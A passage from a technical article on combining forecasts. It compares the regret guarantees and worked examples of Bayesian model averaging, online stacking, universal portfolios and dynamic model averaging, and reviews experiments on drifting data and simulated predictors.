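$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{s_t}{\gamma\,\big(2\epsilon + \sum_{i \le t} s_i^2\big)}, \qquad s_t = \frac{p_1(y_t) - p_2(y_t)}{q_t},$$

with the answer cut off at 0 or 1. The sum of squares has the same form as the curvature of the stacking objective, hence the name Newton. For A and B the slopes $s_t$ stay near 1.5 in size, so the sum grows steadily and the hundredth step is roughly a tenth the size of the tenth. Soft-Bayes with a fixed rate of 0.1 never settles in this way, and its weight on A keeps swinging between about 0.49 and 0.53.

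Exponentiated gradient and Soft-Bayes take on the order of $K$ operations per outcome. The Newton step takes on the order of $K^2$ to update the matrix, and more to find the nearest valid weights. Jézéquel, Ostrovskii and Gaillard (2022), in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection*, put this second step at about $K^3$ operations, while Wang and colleagues' figure comes to about $K^{3.5}$ with ordinary matrix software. This is trivial for ten models, but a thousand models require a billion or more operations per outcome.

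### BMA as the Hedge algorithm

The BMA update is also a special case of Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's online algorithm Hedge (1997). In Hedge, a learner spreads weight over $K$ options, and each option $k$ then incurs a loss $\ell_{t,k}$. The algorithm multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta \ell_{t,k}}$ and rescales the weights. If the loss is the negative log score, $-\log p_k(y_t)$, and $\eta = 1$, the multiplier is $p_k(y_t)$ and the update is Bayes' rule. Waxman and colleagues credit this connection to Volodya Vovk.

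Hedge is exponentiated gradient applied to the weighted average of the models' log scores, $\sum_k w_k \log p_k(y_t)$, while online stacking uses the log score of the averaged forecast, $\log q_t$, where $q_t = \sum_k w_k p_k(y_t)$. Hedge credits model $k$ with $\log p_k(y_t)$, whatever the other models forecast. Online stacking credits it with $p_k(y_t)/q_t$, which is large when the model gives the outcome a much higher density than the pool does, so only online stacking can reward a model for complementing the others.

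Lowering the learning rate does not turn Hedge into stacking, because the weight still moves toward the same single model, only more slowly. With $\eta = 0.1$ the log odds between two models grow a tenth as fast, so in the alternating example A's weight reaches 0.999 after 1,000 outcomes instead of 100. As Orseau and colleagues observe, a model also still loses all its weight if it assigns zero density to a single outcome.

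### BMA's regret against the best model

For the benchmark it is suited to, BMA has an exceptionally strong guarantee, and the proof takes three lines. By the BMA update, each outcome changes a model's weight by the factor

$$\frac{w_{t,k}}{w_{t-1,k}} = \frac{p_k(y_t)}{q_t}.$$

Multiply these equations together for $t = 1, \dots, T$. On the left, everything cancels except the last weight and the first:

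$$\frac{w_{T,k}}{w_{0,k}} = \frac{\prod_t p_k(y_t)}{\prod_t q_t}.$$

Taking logarithms gives the regret against model $k$:

$$\sum_t \log p_k(y_t) - \sum_t \log q_t = \log \frac{\Pr(M_k \mid D_T)}{\Pr(M_k)}.$$

BMA's regret against any model is the log of the ratio of that model's posterior probability to its prior probability. A posterior probability cannot exceed one, so with equal priors on the $K$ models the regret is at most $\log K$, however long the series. BMA cannot outscore the best model, so its regret against that model is never negative.

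In the five-day rain example, model B does slightly better than model A and ends with a posterior probability of 0.53. BMA's regret is therefore $\log(0.53/0.5) = 0.06$. In the 100-outcome alternating example, model A ends with a posterior probability of 0.999, and the regret is 0.69, almost $\log 2$.

A bound that does not grow with $T$ is unusual. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) contrasts it with the standard guarantee for Hedge, which is of order $\sqrt{T \log K}$ when losses are assumed only to be bounded. The log score avoids this growth because the loss of the pooled forecast is exactly $-\log \sum_k w_k e^{-\ell_{t,k}}$, so the proof adds no slack at each round.

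In many applications, $\log K$ is also small beside what the models lose while learning their own parameters. Waxman and colleagues cite a bound for a Bayesian regression on $F$ features, measured against the same regression with the best fixed coefficients $\theta_*$:

$$\frac{\|\theta_*\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{F}{2} \log\!\Big(1 + \frac{T c\, \sigma^2}{F}\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the prior variance of the coefficients and $c$ limits the curvature of the loss. With 50 features, 1,000 outcomes and $c = \sigma^2 = 1$, the second term is 76. Choosing among ten such models by BMA adds at most 2.3.

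### BMA's regret against the best pool

If the best fixed pool scores $\delta$ more per outcome than the best single model, BMA's regret against the pool is at least $\delta T$ after $T$ outcomes, because BMA's total score never exceeds the best model's. In the alternating example, BMA's regret of 41.3 after 100 outcomes would grow to about 406 after 1,000.

Orseau and colleagues add that a Bayesian has no reason to expect anything else, because mixtures of the models lie outside BMA's model class. If no pool has a lasting advantage over the best model, as in the M-closed case, $\delta$ is zero and the problem does not arise.

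### Regret of the fast updates

Online stacking has guarantees against the best pool whose average per outcome goes to zero. For exponentiated gradient, Francesco Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) assumes that every density lies between $c$ and $C$ and derives a regret of at most

$$\frac{C}{c}\sqrt{2T\log K}.$$

Soft-Bayes needs no limits on the densities. With the learning rate tuned to $T$, Orseau and colleagues prove a bound of

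$$2\sqrt{TK\log K} + \log K.$$

The factor $K$ under the root can be replaced by $m$, the number of models that give the highest density at least once, if a small extra term is added. Including many models that are never the best therefore does little harm. Another version uses a changing rate, for forecasters who do not know $T$ in advance.

The online Newton step improves the dependence on time from $\sqrt{T}$ to $\log T$, again for densities between $c$ and $C$. The bound in *Online Learning* is

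$$\frac{\lambda}{2} + \frac{2KC}{c}\log\!\Big(1 + \frac{CT}{4c\lambda}\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant the forecaster chooses, which keeps the early steps small. A logarithmic rate is possible because the exponential of the pool's log score is linear in the weights, and therefore concave, a property known as exp-concavity.

For A and B the ratio $C/c$ is 8. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the three bounds come to:

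| Outcomes | Exponentiated gradient | Soft-Bayes | Online Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 24 | 76 |
| 10,000 | 942 | 236 | 216 |

These bounds are worst cases, and actual regret can be far lower. Soft-Bayes with a rate of 0.1 is only 3.0 behind the best pool after the 100 alternating outcomes. Which bound is lowest depends on the length of the series. The logarithmic bound has such a large constant that, even with two models, it takes thousands of outcomes to become the lowest.

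### Densities near zero

The bound's dependence on the ratio $C/c$ is a serious weakness. Suppose two normal models have standard deviation 1, one centred on 0 and the other on 6, and the outcome is 6. The second model's density at that outcome is $e^{18}$, or about 66 million, times the first's. A bound that multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ by 66 million is too loose to be useful. Normal densities have no positive lower limit $c$, because they fall towards zero as the outcome moves away from the centre.

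The algorithms use the ratio $p_k(y_t)/q_t$, the gradient of the log score. It cannot exceed $1/w_{t,k}$, because the pool's density is at least $w_{t,k}\,p_k(y_t)$. The gradient can therefore become extremely large only if a model that has lost nearly all its weight suddenly forecasts well where the others fail. Waxman and colleagues think this unlikely unless an adversary picks the data, and suggest that bounds based on the observed gradients will be tighter. I would expect that to hold in a stable setting, but an abrupt change in the data could make a discarded model forecast well again.

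Orseau and colleagues construct a case in which exponentiated gradient fails at every learning rate. Two models always predict opposite outcomes, each with complete certainty. The first is wrong throughout the first half of the series, and in the second half the two take turns being right. A high rate makes the weights swing sharply between the models, each time towards the one about to be wrong, and regret grows faster than exponentially. A rate low enough to prevent this leaves the weights almost where they started, and regret grows nearly in proportion to $T$.

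A common fix is to mix the weights with a small uniform share $\alpha$, which *Damped Online Newton Step for Portfolio Selection* (2022) describes as one way to keep the gradients bounded. No model's weight then falls below $\alpha/K$, so no ratio exceeds $K/\alpha$. Mixing adds at most $-\log(1-\alpha)$ to the loss on each outcome. With ten models and $\alpha = 0.01$, the ratios are at most 1,000 and the added loss is at most about 0.01 per outcome. Balancing the smaller ratios against the added loss worsens the regret guarantees, which according to Waxman and colleagues become of order $T^{3/4}$ for exponentiated gradient and $\sqrt{T\log T}$ for the Newton step. Both grow faster than the $\sqrt{T}$ of Soft-Bayes.

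### Cover's universal portfolio

Cover's own solution does not use gradients. Each day, his universal portfolio holds the average of all constantly rebalanced portfolios, weighted by the wealth each would have earned so far. The forecasting equivalent averages the stacking evidence over a prior on $w$, which the previous section described as BMA applied to pools.

Its regret bound has a short proof when there are two models and the prior is uniform. Expand the evidence into assignments that name one model for each date. A pool with fixed weight $w$ on A gives an assignment with $n$ A's a probability of $w^n(1-w)^{T-n}$. The universal portfolio gives it

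$$\int_0^1 w^n (1-w)^{T-n}\, dw = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{n}}.$$

The term $\binom{T}{n} w^n (1-w)^{T-n}$ is a binomial probability, so it is at most one. The fixed pool's probability for every assignment is therefore at most $T+1$ times the universal portfolio's. Both methods multiply these probabilities by the same densities, so the best pool's evidence is also at most $T+1$ times the universal portfolio's. The regret is at most $\log(T+1)$, or 4.6 after 100 outcomes. The argument doesn't limit the densities, so the bound holds even when a density is zero.

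A prior that puts more weight near the corners does slightly better in the worst case. *Online Learning* gives the bound for the Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to one half:

$$\log \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma(T + K/2)}{\Gamma(K/2)\;\Gamma(T + 1/2)}.$$

After 100 outcomes this is 2.9 for two models and 18.2 for ten. For three models it is 5.3, and the expression simplifies to $\log(2T+1)$, which agrees with the formula in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026). Jézéquel and colleagues quote a lower bound showing that no method can guarantee a regret below about 2.5 for two models over the same period, so little room for improvement remains.

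The average over $w$ is hard to compute with many models but easy with two or three, and recent work in statistics uses the method in these small cases. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) applies a two-asset version to prediction sets that must cover the outcome a stated share of the time. *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) uses a two-asset version for hypothesis tests that can stop at any time, and notes that the returns need no upper limit.

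Computing the average is impractical with many models. The fastest known general implementation, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, draws random weights from the posterior, and its running time per outcome grows like $K^4(T+K)^{14}$. For $K=10$ models and $T=100$ outcomes, this expression is about $4 \times 10^{32}$, ignoring constant factors.

### The search for a fast method with logarithmic regret

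Van Erven, Van der Hoeven and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problem*, objected that every leading method was too slow, had suboptimal regret, or assumed bounded gradients, which nobody can guarantee. Several methods have since come closer to avoiding all three problems. The table follows the comparison by Jézéquel and colleagues but omits constants in the regret and logarithmic factors in the running time. $G$ is the largest gradient.

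| Method | Regret against the best fixed pool | Cost per outcome | Needs bounded gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated gradient | $G\sqrt{T\log K}$ | $K$ | Yes |
| Soft-Bayes | $\sqrt{TK\log K}$ | $K$ | No |
| Online Newton step | $GK\log T$ | $K^2$ plus projection | Yes |
| Ada-BARRONS (2018) | $K^2\log^4 T$ | $K^{2.5}T$ | No |
| AdaMix+DONS (2022) | $K^2\log^5 T$ | $K^3$ | No |
| BISONS (2022) | $K^2\log^2 T$ | polynomial in $K$ | No |
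| VB-FTRL (2022) | $K\log T$ | $K^2T$ | No |
| Universal portfolio | $K\log T$ | $K^4T^{14}$ | No |

*Efficient Online Portfolio with Logarithmic Regret* (2018) introduced Ada-BARRONS, the first fast method with a regret of this kind and no limit on the gradients. But powers of $\log T$ can exceed $\sqrt{T}$ until $T$ is very large. Ignoring constants, the AdaMix+DONS bound for two models falls below the $\sqrt{T}$ bound of Soft-Bayes only after about $10^{17}$ outcomes, so Soft-Bayes has the better guarantee for any realistic forecasting record.

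VB-FTRL is the most interesting method for a forecaster because it is close to ordinary stacking. After each outcome, it recomputes the weights to maximise the past log score minus a penalty that depends on the curvature of that score. The penalty prevents the wild early weights that result from recomputing without it. Jézéquel and colleagues derive the method as an approximation to the universal portfolio and say it can handle thousands of models and outcomes on a personal computer.

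Regret depends on the form of the penalty. Van Erven and colleagues had asked about a simpler penalty based only on the logarithms of the weights. Zimmert, Agarwal and Kale (2022) showed in *Pushing the Efficiency-Regret Pareto Frontier for Online Learning of Portfolios* that regret under this simpler penalty can grow exponentially with the number of models.

More recent work has mostly reduced computation or changed the benchmark. Wang and colleagues sped up the online Newton step by letting the weights leave the valid region temporarily before projecting them back. The number of slow projections then grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $T$, and the regret still grows at the $\log T$ rate. Their method still assumes bounded gradients.

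Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Dynamic Portfolios*, list VB-FTRL and AdaMix+DONS as the two methods with the best trade-offs between regret and computation against a fixed pool. Their own results concern a benchmark whose weights may change over time. Let $P$ be the total distance the weights move. When $\sqrt{KTP}$ is at most of order $T$, no method can guarantee regret of a lower order than $\sqrt{KTP}$ against every such benchmark. This is the rate for ordinary convex losses, so the curvature of the log score, which gives regret of order $\log T$ against a fixed pool, no longer helps in the worst case. The curvature does help when the weights change in a few jumps. With $S$ jumps, adding a fixed-share step to the universal portfolio gives regret of order $K(1+S)\log(KT)$.

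### Running both rules at once

A forecaster who does not know whether one model or a pool will do best can run both BMA and online stacking. Waxman and colleagues propose treating the two combined forecasts as models and applying BMA to them, starting from equal weights.

Applying the regret identity twice bounds the hybrid's regret. The outer BMA loses at most $\log 2$ to either combined forecast, and the inner BMA loses at most $\log K$ to the best model. The hybrid's regret against the best model is therefore at most $\log K + \log 2$. Its regret against the best pool is at most that of online stacking plus $\log 2$. BMA's tendency to settle on one candidate is useful at the outer level, where the task is to find the better of two forecasts.

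The previous section's two 100-outcome examples show how this works out. A direct calculation gives these regrets against the best fixed pool, which is A alone when A is always better:

| Rule | A and B take turns | A always better |
|---|---|---|
| BMA | 41.3 | 0.7 |
| Soft-Bayes, rate 0.1 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Universal portfolio, uniform prior | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Hybrid of BMA and Soft-Bayes | 3.7 | 1.4 |

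In each case, the hybrid's total loss is 0.7 higher than that of the better of its two parts, which is the $\log 2$ in the bound. When A is always better, most of Soft-Bayes's loss comes from its slow start. Orseau and colleagues prove that its regret against a single model is at most $\tfrac{1}{\eta}\log K$, so at a rate of 0.1 its regret can be up to ten times BMA's maximum.

Since the BMA evidence is linear in the prior probabilities, the two-layer hybrid is the same as ordinary BMA over $K+1$ forecasts, with a prior probability of one half on the stacked forecast and $1/(2K)$ on each model. A forecaster can therefore change the priors to lower the limit on regret against some forecasts, at the expense of a higher limit against others. Equal priors on all $K+1$ forecasts would limit the regret to $\log(K+1)$ against each of them. With ten models that limit is 2.4, compared with the hybrid's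 3.0 against the best model and 0.7 against the stacked forecast.

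## When the best weights change over time or with circumstances

Most of the regret bounds above compare a forecaster with the best fixed weights. If the models' relative accuracy changes, even a pool with those weights can forecast badly. Suppose we sort the 100 outcomes on which A and B alternate, so that A is the better model for the first 50 and B for the last 50. The best fixed pool still gives A a weight of 0.512 and scores −85.7, because order does not affect a fixed pool. Switching from A to B after the 50th outcome would score −29.0.

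BMA scores −127.0 because it never switches to B. By the halfway point, the odds in favour of A are $8^{50}$ to 1. Each later outcome divides them by 7, so B would need 54 good outcomes to catch up, and it gets only 50.

A model can also forecast better under some conditions than others, regardless of the date. If the forecaster can observe those conditions in advance, the weights can depend on them. Otherwise, the forecaster has to infer from recent scores that the best weights have changed.

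### Rolling windows

The simplest remedy is to choose the stacking weights using only the last $h$ outcomes. This assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past and that older outcomes are irrelevant. With a window of 20 in the sorted example, A's weight stays at one for the first two outcomes after the change, then falls steadily to zero at the 18th outcome after the change.

A short window adapts quickly but leaves few outcomes to estimate the weights from. If nothing is changing, the discarded data would have improved the estimates. Waxman and colleagues make this objection to the windowed pools that economists have used.

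### Dynamic model averaging

Dynamic model averaging (DMA) discounts old evidence gradually. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler (2010), in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, start from the assumption that one model governs the system at any moment, but that its identity occasionally changes. A full treatment would need the probability of moving from each model to every other, which is $K^2$ numbers. They avoid specifying these by raising the old weights to a power $\alpha$, slightly below one, before applying Bayes' rule:

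$$w_{t,k} = \frac{w_{t-1,k}^{\alpha}\; p_k(y_t \mid \text{past})}{\sum_j w_{t-1,j}^{\alpha}\; p_j(y_t \mid \text{past})}.$$

The power flattens the weights. With $\alpha = 0.99$, odds of 99 to 1 become 95 to 1 before the next outcome arrives, and with $\alpha = 0.9$ they become 63 to 1. Raftery and colleagues add a tiny constant to each flattened weight so that one freak observation cannot leave a weight stuck at zero through rounding. *The Time-Varying Multivariate Autoregressive Index Model* (2022) points out that $\alpha = 1$ gives BMA and $\alpha = 0$ gives every model the same weight in every forecast. *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window* (2014) describes a variant that forecasts with only the model with the highest current weight.

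To see why the weights no longer settle, start from equal weights, ignore the small constant and apply the update repeatedly. The log odds between two models become

$$\log \frac{w_{T,j}}{w_{T,k}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha^{\,T-t}\Big[\log p_j(y_t \mid \text{past}) - \log p_k(y_t \mid \text{past})\Big].$$

This is BMA's formula with older score differences discounted. At $\alpha = 0.99$, an outcome from 100 dates ago counts 37 per cent as much as the latest one. Raftery and colleagues give the effective window as $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 100 outcomes at $\alpha = 0.99$ and 10 at $\alpha = 0.9$. If model $j$ scores $\delta$ more per outcome than another model on average, BMA's log odds in favour of $j$ grow roughly as $\delta T$, but DMA's level off around $\delta/(1-\alpha)$. In the sorted example, B overtakes A 36 outcomes after the change if $\alpha = 0.99$, and 7 outcomes after it if $\alpha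 = 0.9$.

Raftery and colleagues developed dynamic model averaging (DMA) to predict the thickness of metal strip leaving a rolling mill, using 19,058 measurements. With three candidate models, the weight on the best soon approached one, though the others occasionally regained some weight. With 17 candidates, DMA's mean squared error was 68.9 in the unstable opening period, compared with 77.5 for the best of the original three models alone. Afterwards the errors were nearly equal, at 20.6 for DMA and 20.7 for the single model. Some of the early gain may come from the 14 added models rather than from averaging. Raftery and colleagues also discounted old data at the same rate when estimating each model's coefficients, so both the coefficients and the weights adapted over time.

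Forgetting also makes it harder to identify the true model when there is one. In one simulation, the true model changed after 12,000 measurements. The model that was true at the time had the highest weight in 69 per cent of periods before the change and 65 per cent afterwards. Even with thousands of measurements from one regime, DMA sets the weights as if there were only about a hundred.

### Switching between models

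Fixed share, the method of Herbster and Warmuth that lies between BMA and a constant pool, handles change by assuming that a switch can happen at any date. After each Bayesian update, it moves a small share $s$ of the total weight into an equal split:

$$\tilde w_{t,k} = (1-s)\,w_{t,k} + \frac{s}{K}.$$

The forecaster uses $\tilde w_{t,k}$ for the next forecast, so $s$ is the assumed probability of a new draw at each date. No model's weight can fall below $s/K$, so the time a model takes to recover does not depend on how long it performed badly. In the sorted example with $s = 0.01$, B overtakes A three outcomes after the change.

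Related methods replace the equal split with other transition probabilities, which helps if the forecaster knows that certain regimes tend to follow others. The general update multiplies the vector of weights by a matrix of those probabilities. DMA approximates this calculation by raising the weights to a power.

### Forgetting does not find the best pool

Like BMA, DMA and fixed share credit each model with its own predictive density, so neither rewards a model for complementing the others.

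The following totals, calculated directly from the formulas, compare the sorted series with the original one, in which the better model alternates:

| Method | One change halfway | A and B take turns |
|---|---|---|
| BMA | −127.0 | −127.0 |
| DMA, $\alpha = 0.99$ | −97.9 | −127.1 |
| DMA, $\alpha = 0.9$ | −43.2 | −126.4 |
| Fixed share, $s = 0.01$ | −35.2 | −127.1 |
| Stacking on the last 20 outcomes | −45.8 | −88.4 |
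| Best fixed pool in hindsight | −85.7 | −85.7 |

After a single change, fast forgetting and fixed share do far better than any fixed pool. When the models alternate as the better forecaster, both methods score about the same as BMA, and only stacking comes close to the best pool. At $\alpha = 0.9$, DMA keeps both models in the forecast but gives more weight to the wrong one. A's weight is about 0.83 before the outcomes that B forecasts well and 0.41 before those that A forecasts well.

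DMA can miss the best pool even when nothing changes. In the rain example, with a true chance of 0.6, equal weights on the two models are best every day. With $\alpha = 0.99$, DMA's log odds average 2.4 in favour of B, with a standard deviation of about 6.2. About half the time, one model has more than 99 per cent of the weight, and luck over the past few months largely determines which. Lowering $\alpha$ brings the weights closer to equal, which suits this example but would not help if the best weights were 0.9 and 0.1.

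### Letting the pool itself drift

The discounted online Newton step adds forgetting to a method that does target the pool's log score. The ordinary Newton step accumulates a matrix of squared gradients, and its steps shrink as that matrix grows. The discounted version, in the notation of the earlier Newton update, replaces the running total with

$$A_t = \beta A_{t-1} + (1-\beta)A_0 + g_t g_t^\top,$$

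where $\beta$ is slightly below one. The matrix then stops growing, so the steps stop shrinking. For A and B with $\beta = 0.99$, the steps level off at roughly the size of the ordinary method's hundredth step. The assumption is that the best pool moves gradually enough for steps of that size to follow it. Waxman and colleagues note that the method has regret guarantees against weights that vary over time.

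Dynamic prediction pools treat the weights as unobserved quantities that change over time according to a random process. In *Dynamic prediction pools*, Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2016) estimate such weights for two models of the US economy, only one of which includes financial frictions, such as limits on borrowing. The model with frictions forecast better in periods of financial distress and worse in calm ones.

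A simple version for two models lets a hidden number $z_t$ drift according to $z_t = \rho z_{t-1} + \text{noise}$ and converts it to a weight $w_t$ between 0 and 1. Given the weight, the outcome $y_t$ has the pool's density, $w_t\,p_1(y_t) + (1-w_t)\,p_2(y_t)$. The forecaster then uses Bayes' rule to update beliefs about the current weight rather than about which model is true, so the weight doesn't have to settle near 0 or 1. This method requires an additional assumption about the process for $z_t$. If the process allows only slow drift, the pool will respond late to a sudden crisis, but if it allows fast drift, a few lucky forecasts can change the weights a lot.

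### Weights that depend on inputs

All the methods so far adjust to a change only after it has affected the scores. A forecaster who knows what the models' accuracy depends on can anticipate the change. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* gives an example in which an input $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an event happens with probability $x$. One model ignores $x$ and always forecasts 0.5, and the other forecasts $\sqrt{x}$. The second model has the better average log score, −0.58 against −0.69, but the first is better when $x$ is between 0.25 and 0.67. Using the first model in that range and the second elsewhere raises the average to about −0.56.

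Hierarchical stacking lets each weight be a function of the inputs, $w_k(x)$. An unrestricted score $a_k(x)$ for each model determines the weights:

$$w_k(x) = \frac{e^{a_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{a_j(x)}}, \qquad a_K(x) = 0.$$

The forecaster then treats the stacking objective as a log likelihood and adds a prior:

$$\log p(w \mid D) = \log p(w) + \sum_{i} \log q_i(w) + \text{constant}, \qquad q_i(w) = \sum_{k} p_k(y_i \mid y_{-i})\, w_k(x_i).$$

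Here $q_i(w)$ is the pool's leave-one-out density at outcome $i$. For a time series, one-step densities replace the leave-one-out ones. The final weights are posterior means. The joint posterior mode would be useless because the posterior density becomes infinite where the weights do not vary.

When the input is a category, such as a US state, the score for model $k$ in category $j$ has a normal prior with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. As $\sigma_k$ goes to zero, every category gets the same weights, as in ordinary stacking. As $\sigma_k$ goes to infinity, each category gets its own stacking weights, estimated from its own data alone. Estimating $\sigma_k$ from the data gives weights between these extremes, and the scores for categories with few observations stay closest to the shared mean $\mu_k$. For a continuous input, Haines and Goold (2024), whose software package *BayesBlend*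 fits these models, give the simple form $a_k(x) = \alpha_k + \beta_k x$, with a shared prior on the slopes $\beta_k$.

The potential gain is large when the models differ sharply. If no model is best for more than a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs, choosing the best one for each input beats ordinary stacking by at least $-\log \rho$ per outcome, minus an error that shrinks as the models become more distinct. For A and B, the relevant input is whether the date is odd or even, so $\rho = 0.5$ and the bound is about 0.69 before subtracting the error. The actual gain is 0.57 because the two models are not distinct enough for the error to vanish.

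Realising the gain is harder, because each observation is only one noisy indication of which model is better near that input. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* tests this on five models of whether households in Bangladesh would switch wells. Only 7 per cent of respondents had a high-school education, and stacking without a shared prior gave that group weights close to zero or one. Hierarchical stacking had the best log score on held-out households, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. Stacking without the shared prior had the worst calibration error.

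The same paper forecasts polls for the 2016 US presidential election using weights that vary both over time and by state. Each forecast combined eight models, using only the previous four weeks to set their weights. Hierarchical stacking again scored best, followed by ordinary stacking, separate stacking in each state and selection of a single model. Its lead was largest early in the year, when states had few polls.

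Weights that depend on inputs rely on the same conditions favouring the same models in future. If that holds, the weights remain appropriate when the mix of conditions changes, for instance when a survey's mix of households differs from the one a forecaster cares about. They do not protect against a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* suggests handling such a change by adding time as an input or giving recent observations more weight in the likelihood.

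### Five experiments with drifting data

Waxman and colleagues compared several of these methods on five regression data sets. Their candidates were five versions of one flexible regression model, which differed in how quickly they let their own coefficients drift. The researchers tuned the models on the first 1,000 points and then updated the weights after each new outcome. The figures are average log scores per outcome, each the median over repeated trials:

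| Method | Kuka #1 | Elevators | CaData | SARCOS | CPU Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMA | 0.61 | −0.59 | −0.84 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| DMA, $\alpha = 0.99$ | 0.69 | −0.59 | −0.81 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| DMA, $\alpha = 0.95$ | 0.73 | −0.59 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| DMA, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.75 | −0.60 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.56 | −0.58 | −0.81 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Soft-Bayes | 0.70 | −0.58 | −0.81 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
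| Online Newton step | 0.70 | −0.58 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Discounted Newton | 0.73 | −0.58 | −0.80 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Best fixed pool in hindsight | 0.66 | −0.57 | −0.81 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The differences are largest on Kuka #1, which comes from a real robot arm whose inputs shift over time. Most of the adaptive methods beat the best fixed pool there, even though its weights were chosen in hindsight. DMA at 0.9 scored highest, with 0.75, so strong forgetting can beat stacking when the data drift fast. BMA scored 0.61, which means DMA's typical predictive density was about 15 per cent higher. Exponentiated gradient scored lowest, with 0.56, even though Waxman and colleagues had smoothed its updates on the two robot data sets to control severe instability.

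The introduction to their paper says that online stacking significantly outperformed DMA in all cases tested, but that does not hold for DMA at 0.9 on Kuka #1. DMA at 0.9 leads discounted Newton by only 0.02 there, and discounted Newton's 10th and 90th percentile results were 0.69 and 0.74. They also left discounted Newton's discount at 0.99, untuned. With both methods at 0.99, discounted Newton leads DMA by 0.73 to 0.69. Changing DMA's forgetting factor from 0.99 to 0.9 made a bigger difference than that gap.

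The choice of candidates may also have helped DMA. The five models differ mainly in how fast they adapt, so one may be clearly the best at any given moment, as DMA assumes. Models with complementary strengths would favour stacking more.

On Elevators, an aircraft-control dataset, all methods scored within 0.03 of each other. The best fixed pool came first and DMA at 0.9 came last, so strong forgetting made the score slightly worse there.

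A forecaster who does not know how fast the data will drift can run discounted Newton and DMA with each of the three forgetting factors, then apply BMA to the four combined forecasts. By the regret identity for BMA, the total score of the result is at most $\log 4 = 1.4$ below that of the best of the four. On Kuka #1, the total scores of DMA at 0.99 and at 0.9 differ by more than this after about 23 outcomes.

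## What comparisons on simulated and real forecasts have found

The results of any comparison depend on when the researchers set the weights. The best fixed pool in hindsight always scores at least as well as equal weights or the best single model on the outcomes used to choose it, so its score shows only how much there was to gain from combining. To test whether a forecaster could have achieved that gain, researchers have to set the weights before each forecast, using only past outcomes, and then score that forecast. BMA and equal weights meet this requirement automatically, but the best single model does not because nobody knows at the start which model it will be.

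### Fifteen weak predictors

Yao and colleagues and Waxman and colleagues took their simulations with 15 weak predictors, mentioned earlier, from Breiman's 1996 paper on stacking. The predictors are independent, each with mean 5 and variance 1, and together they explain 80 per cent of the outcome's variance. Their coefficients range from 0.11 to 0.76. Each candidate model in the M-open setting uses a single predictor, while the largest candidate in the M-closed setting uses all 15 and is the true model.

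Yao and colleagues fitted models and weights to samples of 5 to 200 outcomes and scored the combined forecasts on 200 new outcomes, repeating this 100 times. Waxman and colleagues forecast 5,000 outcomes one at a time, revising the weights after each. Both groups scored stacking on outcomes that had not been used to set its weights, but neither included equal weights in the comparison.

In the M-open version, stacking performed best of the seven methods that Yao and colleagues compared, even in small samples. BMA beat picking a single model, but its lead disappeared as the sample grew and its weight settled on one model. A softened form of pseudo-BMA did better than BMA but worse than stacking. It computes the weights many times, randomly reweighting the observations each time, and averages the results, which keeps the weights away from zero and one. In the longer experiment by Waxman and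 colleagues, online stacking beat BMA by a wide margin, and online stacking's final weights were close to those of the best fixed pool.

This advantage held when the candidates were similar. In another simulation by Yao and colleagues, the outcome depended on three predictors and each candidate used one of them. Sample sizes ranged from 4 to 50, and at moderate sizes stacking and softened pseudo-BMA beat all the other methods, even when the predictors had a correlation of 0.9.

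The fifteen M-open candidates were very poor models, however. As written in both papers, they have no intercept, although the outcome averages about 36 and each predictor averages 5. A model can match the outcome's average only by multiplying its predictor by about 7, which also multiplies the predictor's random variation by 7. Calculating from these settings gives each model's errors a standard deviation of at least 6.6, compared with 2.2 for the outcome itself. No pool of such wide forecasts can average a log score above about −2.8. A forecaster who ignored the predictors and reported a normal distribution with the outcome's mean and variance would average −2.2. Stacking made better use of these poor models than BMA did, but adding one simple model to the list would have helped far more.

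### Why the two M-closed results disagree

Waxman and colleagues found that BMA performed best when the true model was among the candidates. Yao and colleagues also included the true model, but BMA did badly in their experiment, and they describe its forecasts in larger samples as much worse than those of almost every other method. Stacking's only problem in that experiment was instability in extremely small samples.

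A rough calculation shows how much the wide priors of Yao and colleagues could matter for the fifteenth and weakest predictor, whose coefficient is 0.11. With 200 outcomes, including it raises the log likelihood by about 1.9. But the prior on its coefficient lowers the log marginal likelihood by roughly the logarithm of the ratio of the prior scale to the standard error of the estimate, which is 5.0 at their scale of 10. The net loss of 3.1 puts the odds at about 20 to 1 in favour of the model without this predictor over the true model. With a prior scale of 0.5, the reduction is only 2.0 and the odds are about even.

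Tuning the priors, as Waxman and colleagues did, therefore removes most of the disadvantage. Their longer record would probably have removed it even without tuning. With 5,000 outcomes, the gain from the fifteenth predictor grows to about 34, while the penalty from the wide prior rises only to 6.6. Because the two experiments differ in both prior tuning and record length, comparing them cannot show how much each one mattered.

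The priors also explain BMA's choice of model better than they explain its bad forecasts. With 200 outcomes, leaving out such a weak predictor lowers the expected log score by less than 0.01 per outcome. Either some other part of the calculation worsened BMA's forecasts in that experiment, or the gap was smaller than the description suggests.

### Three models of the US economy

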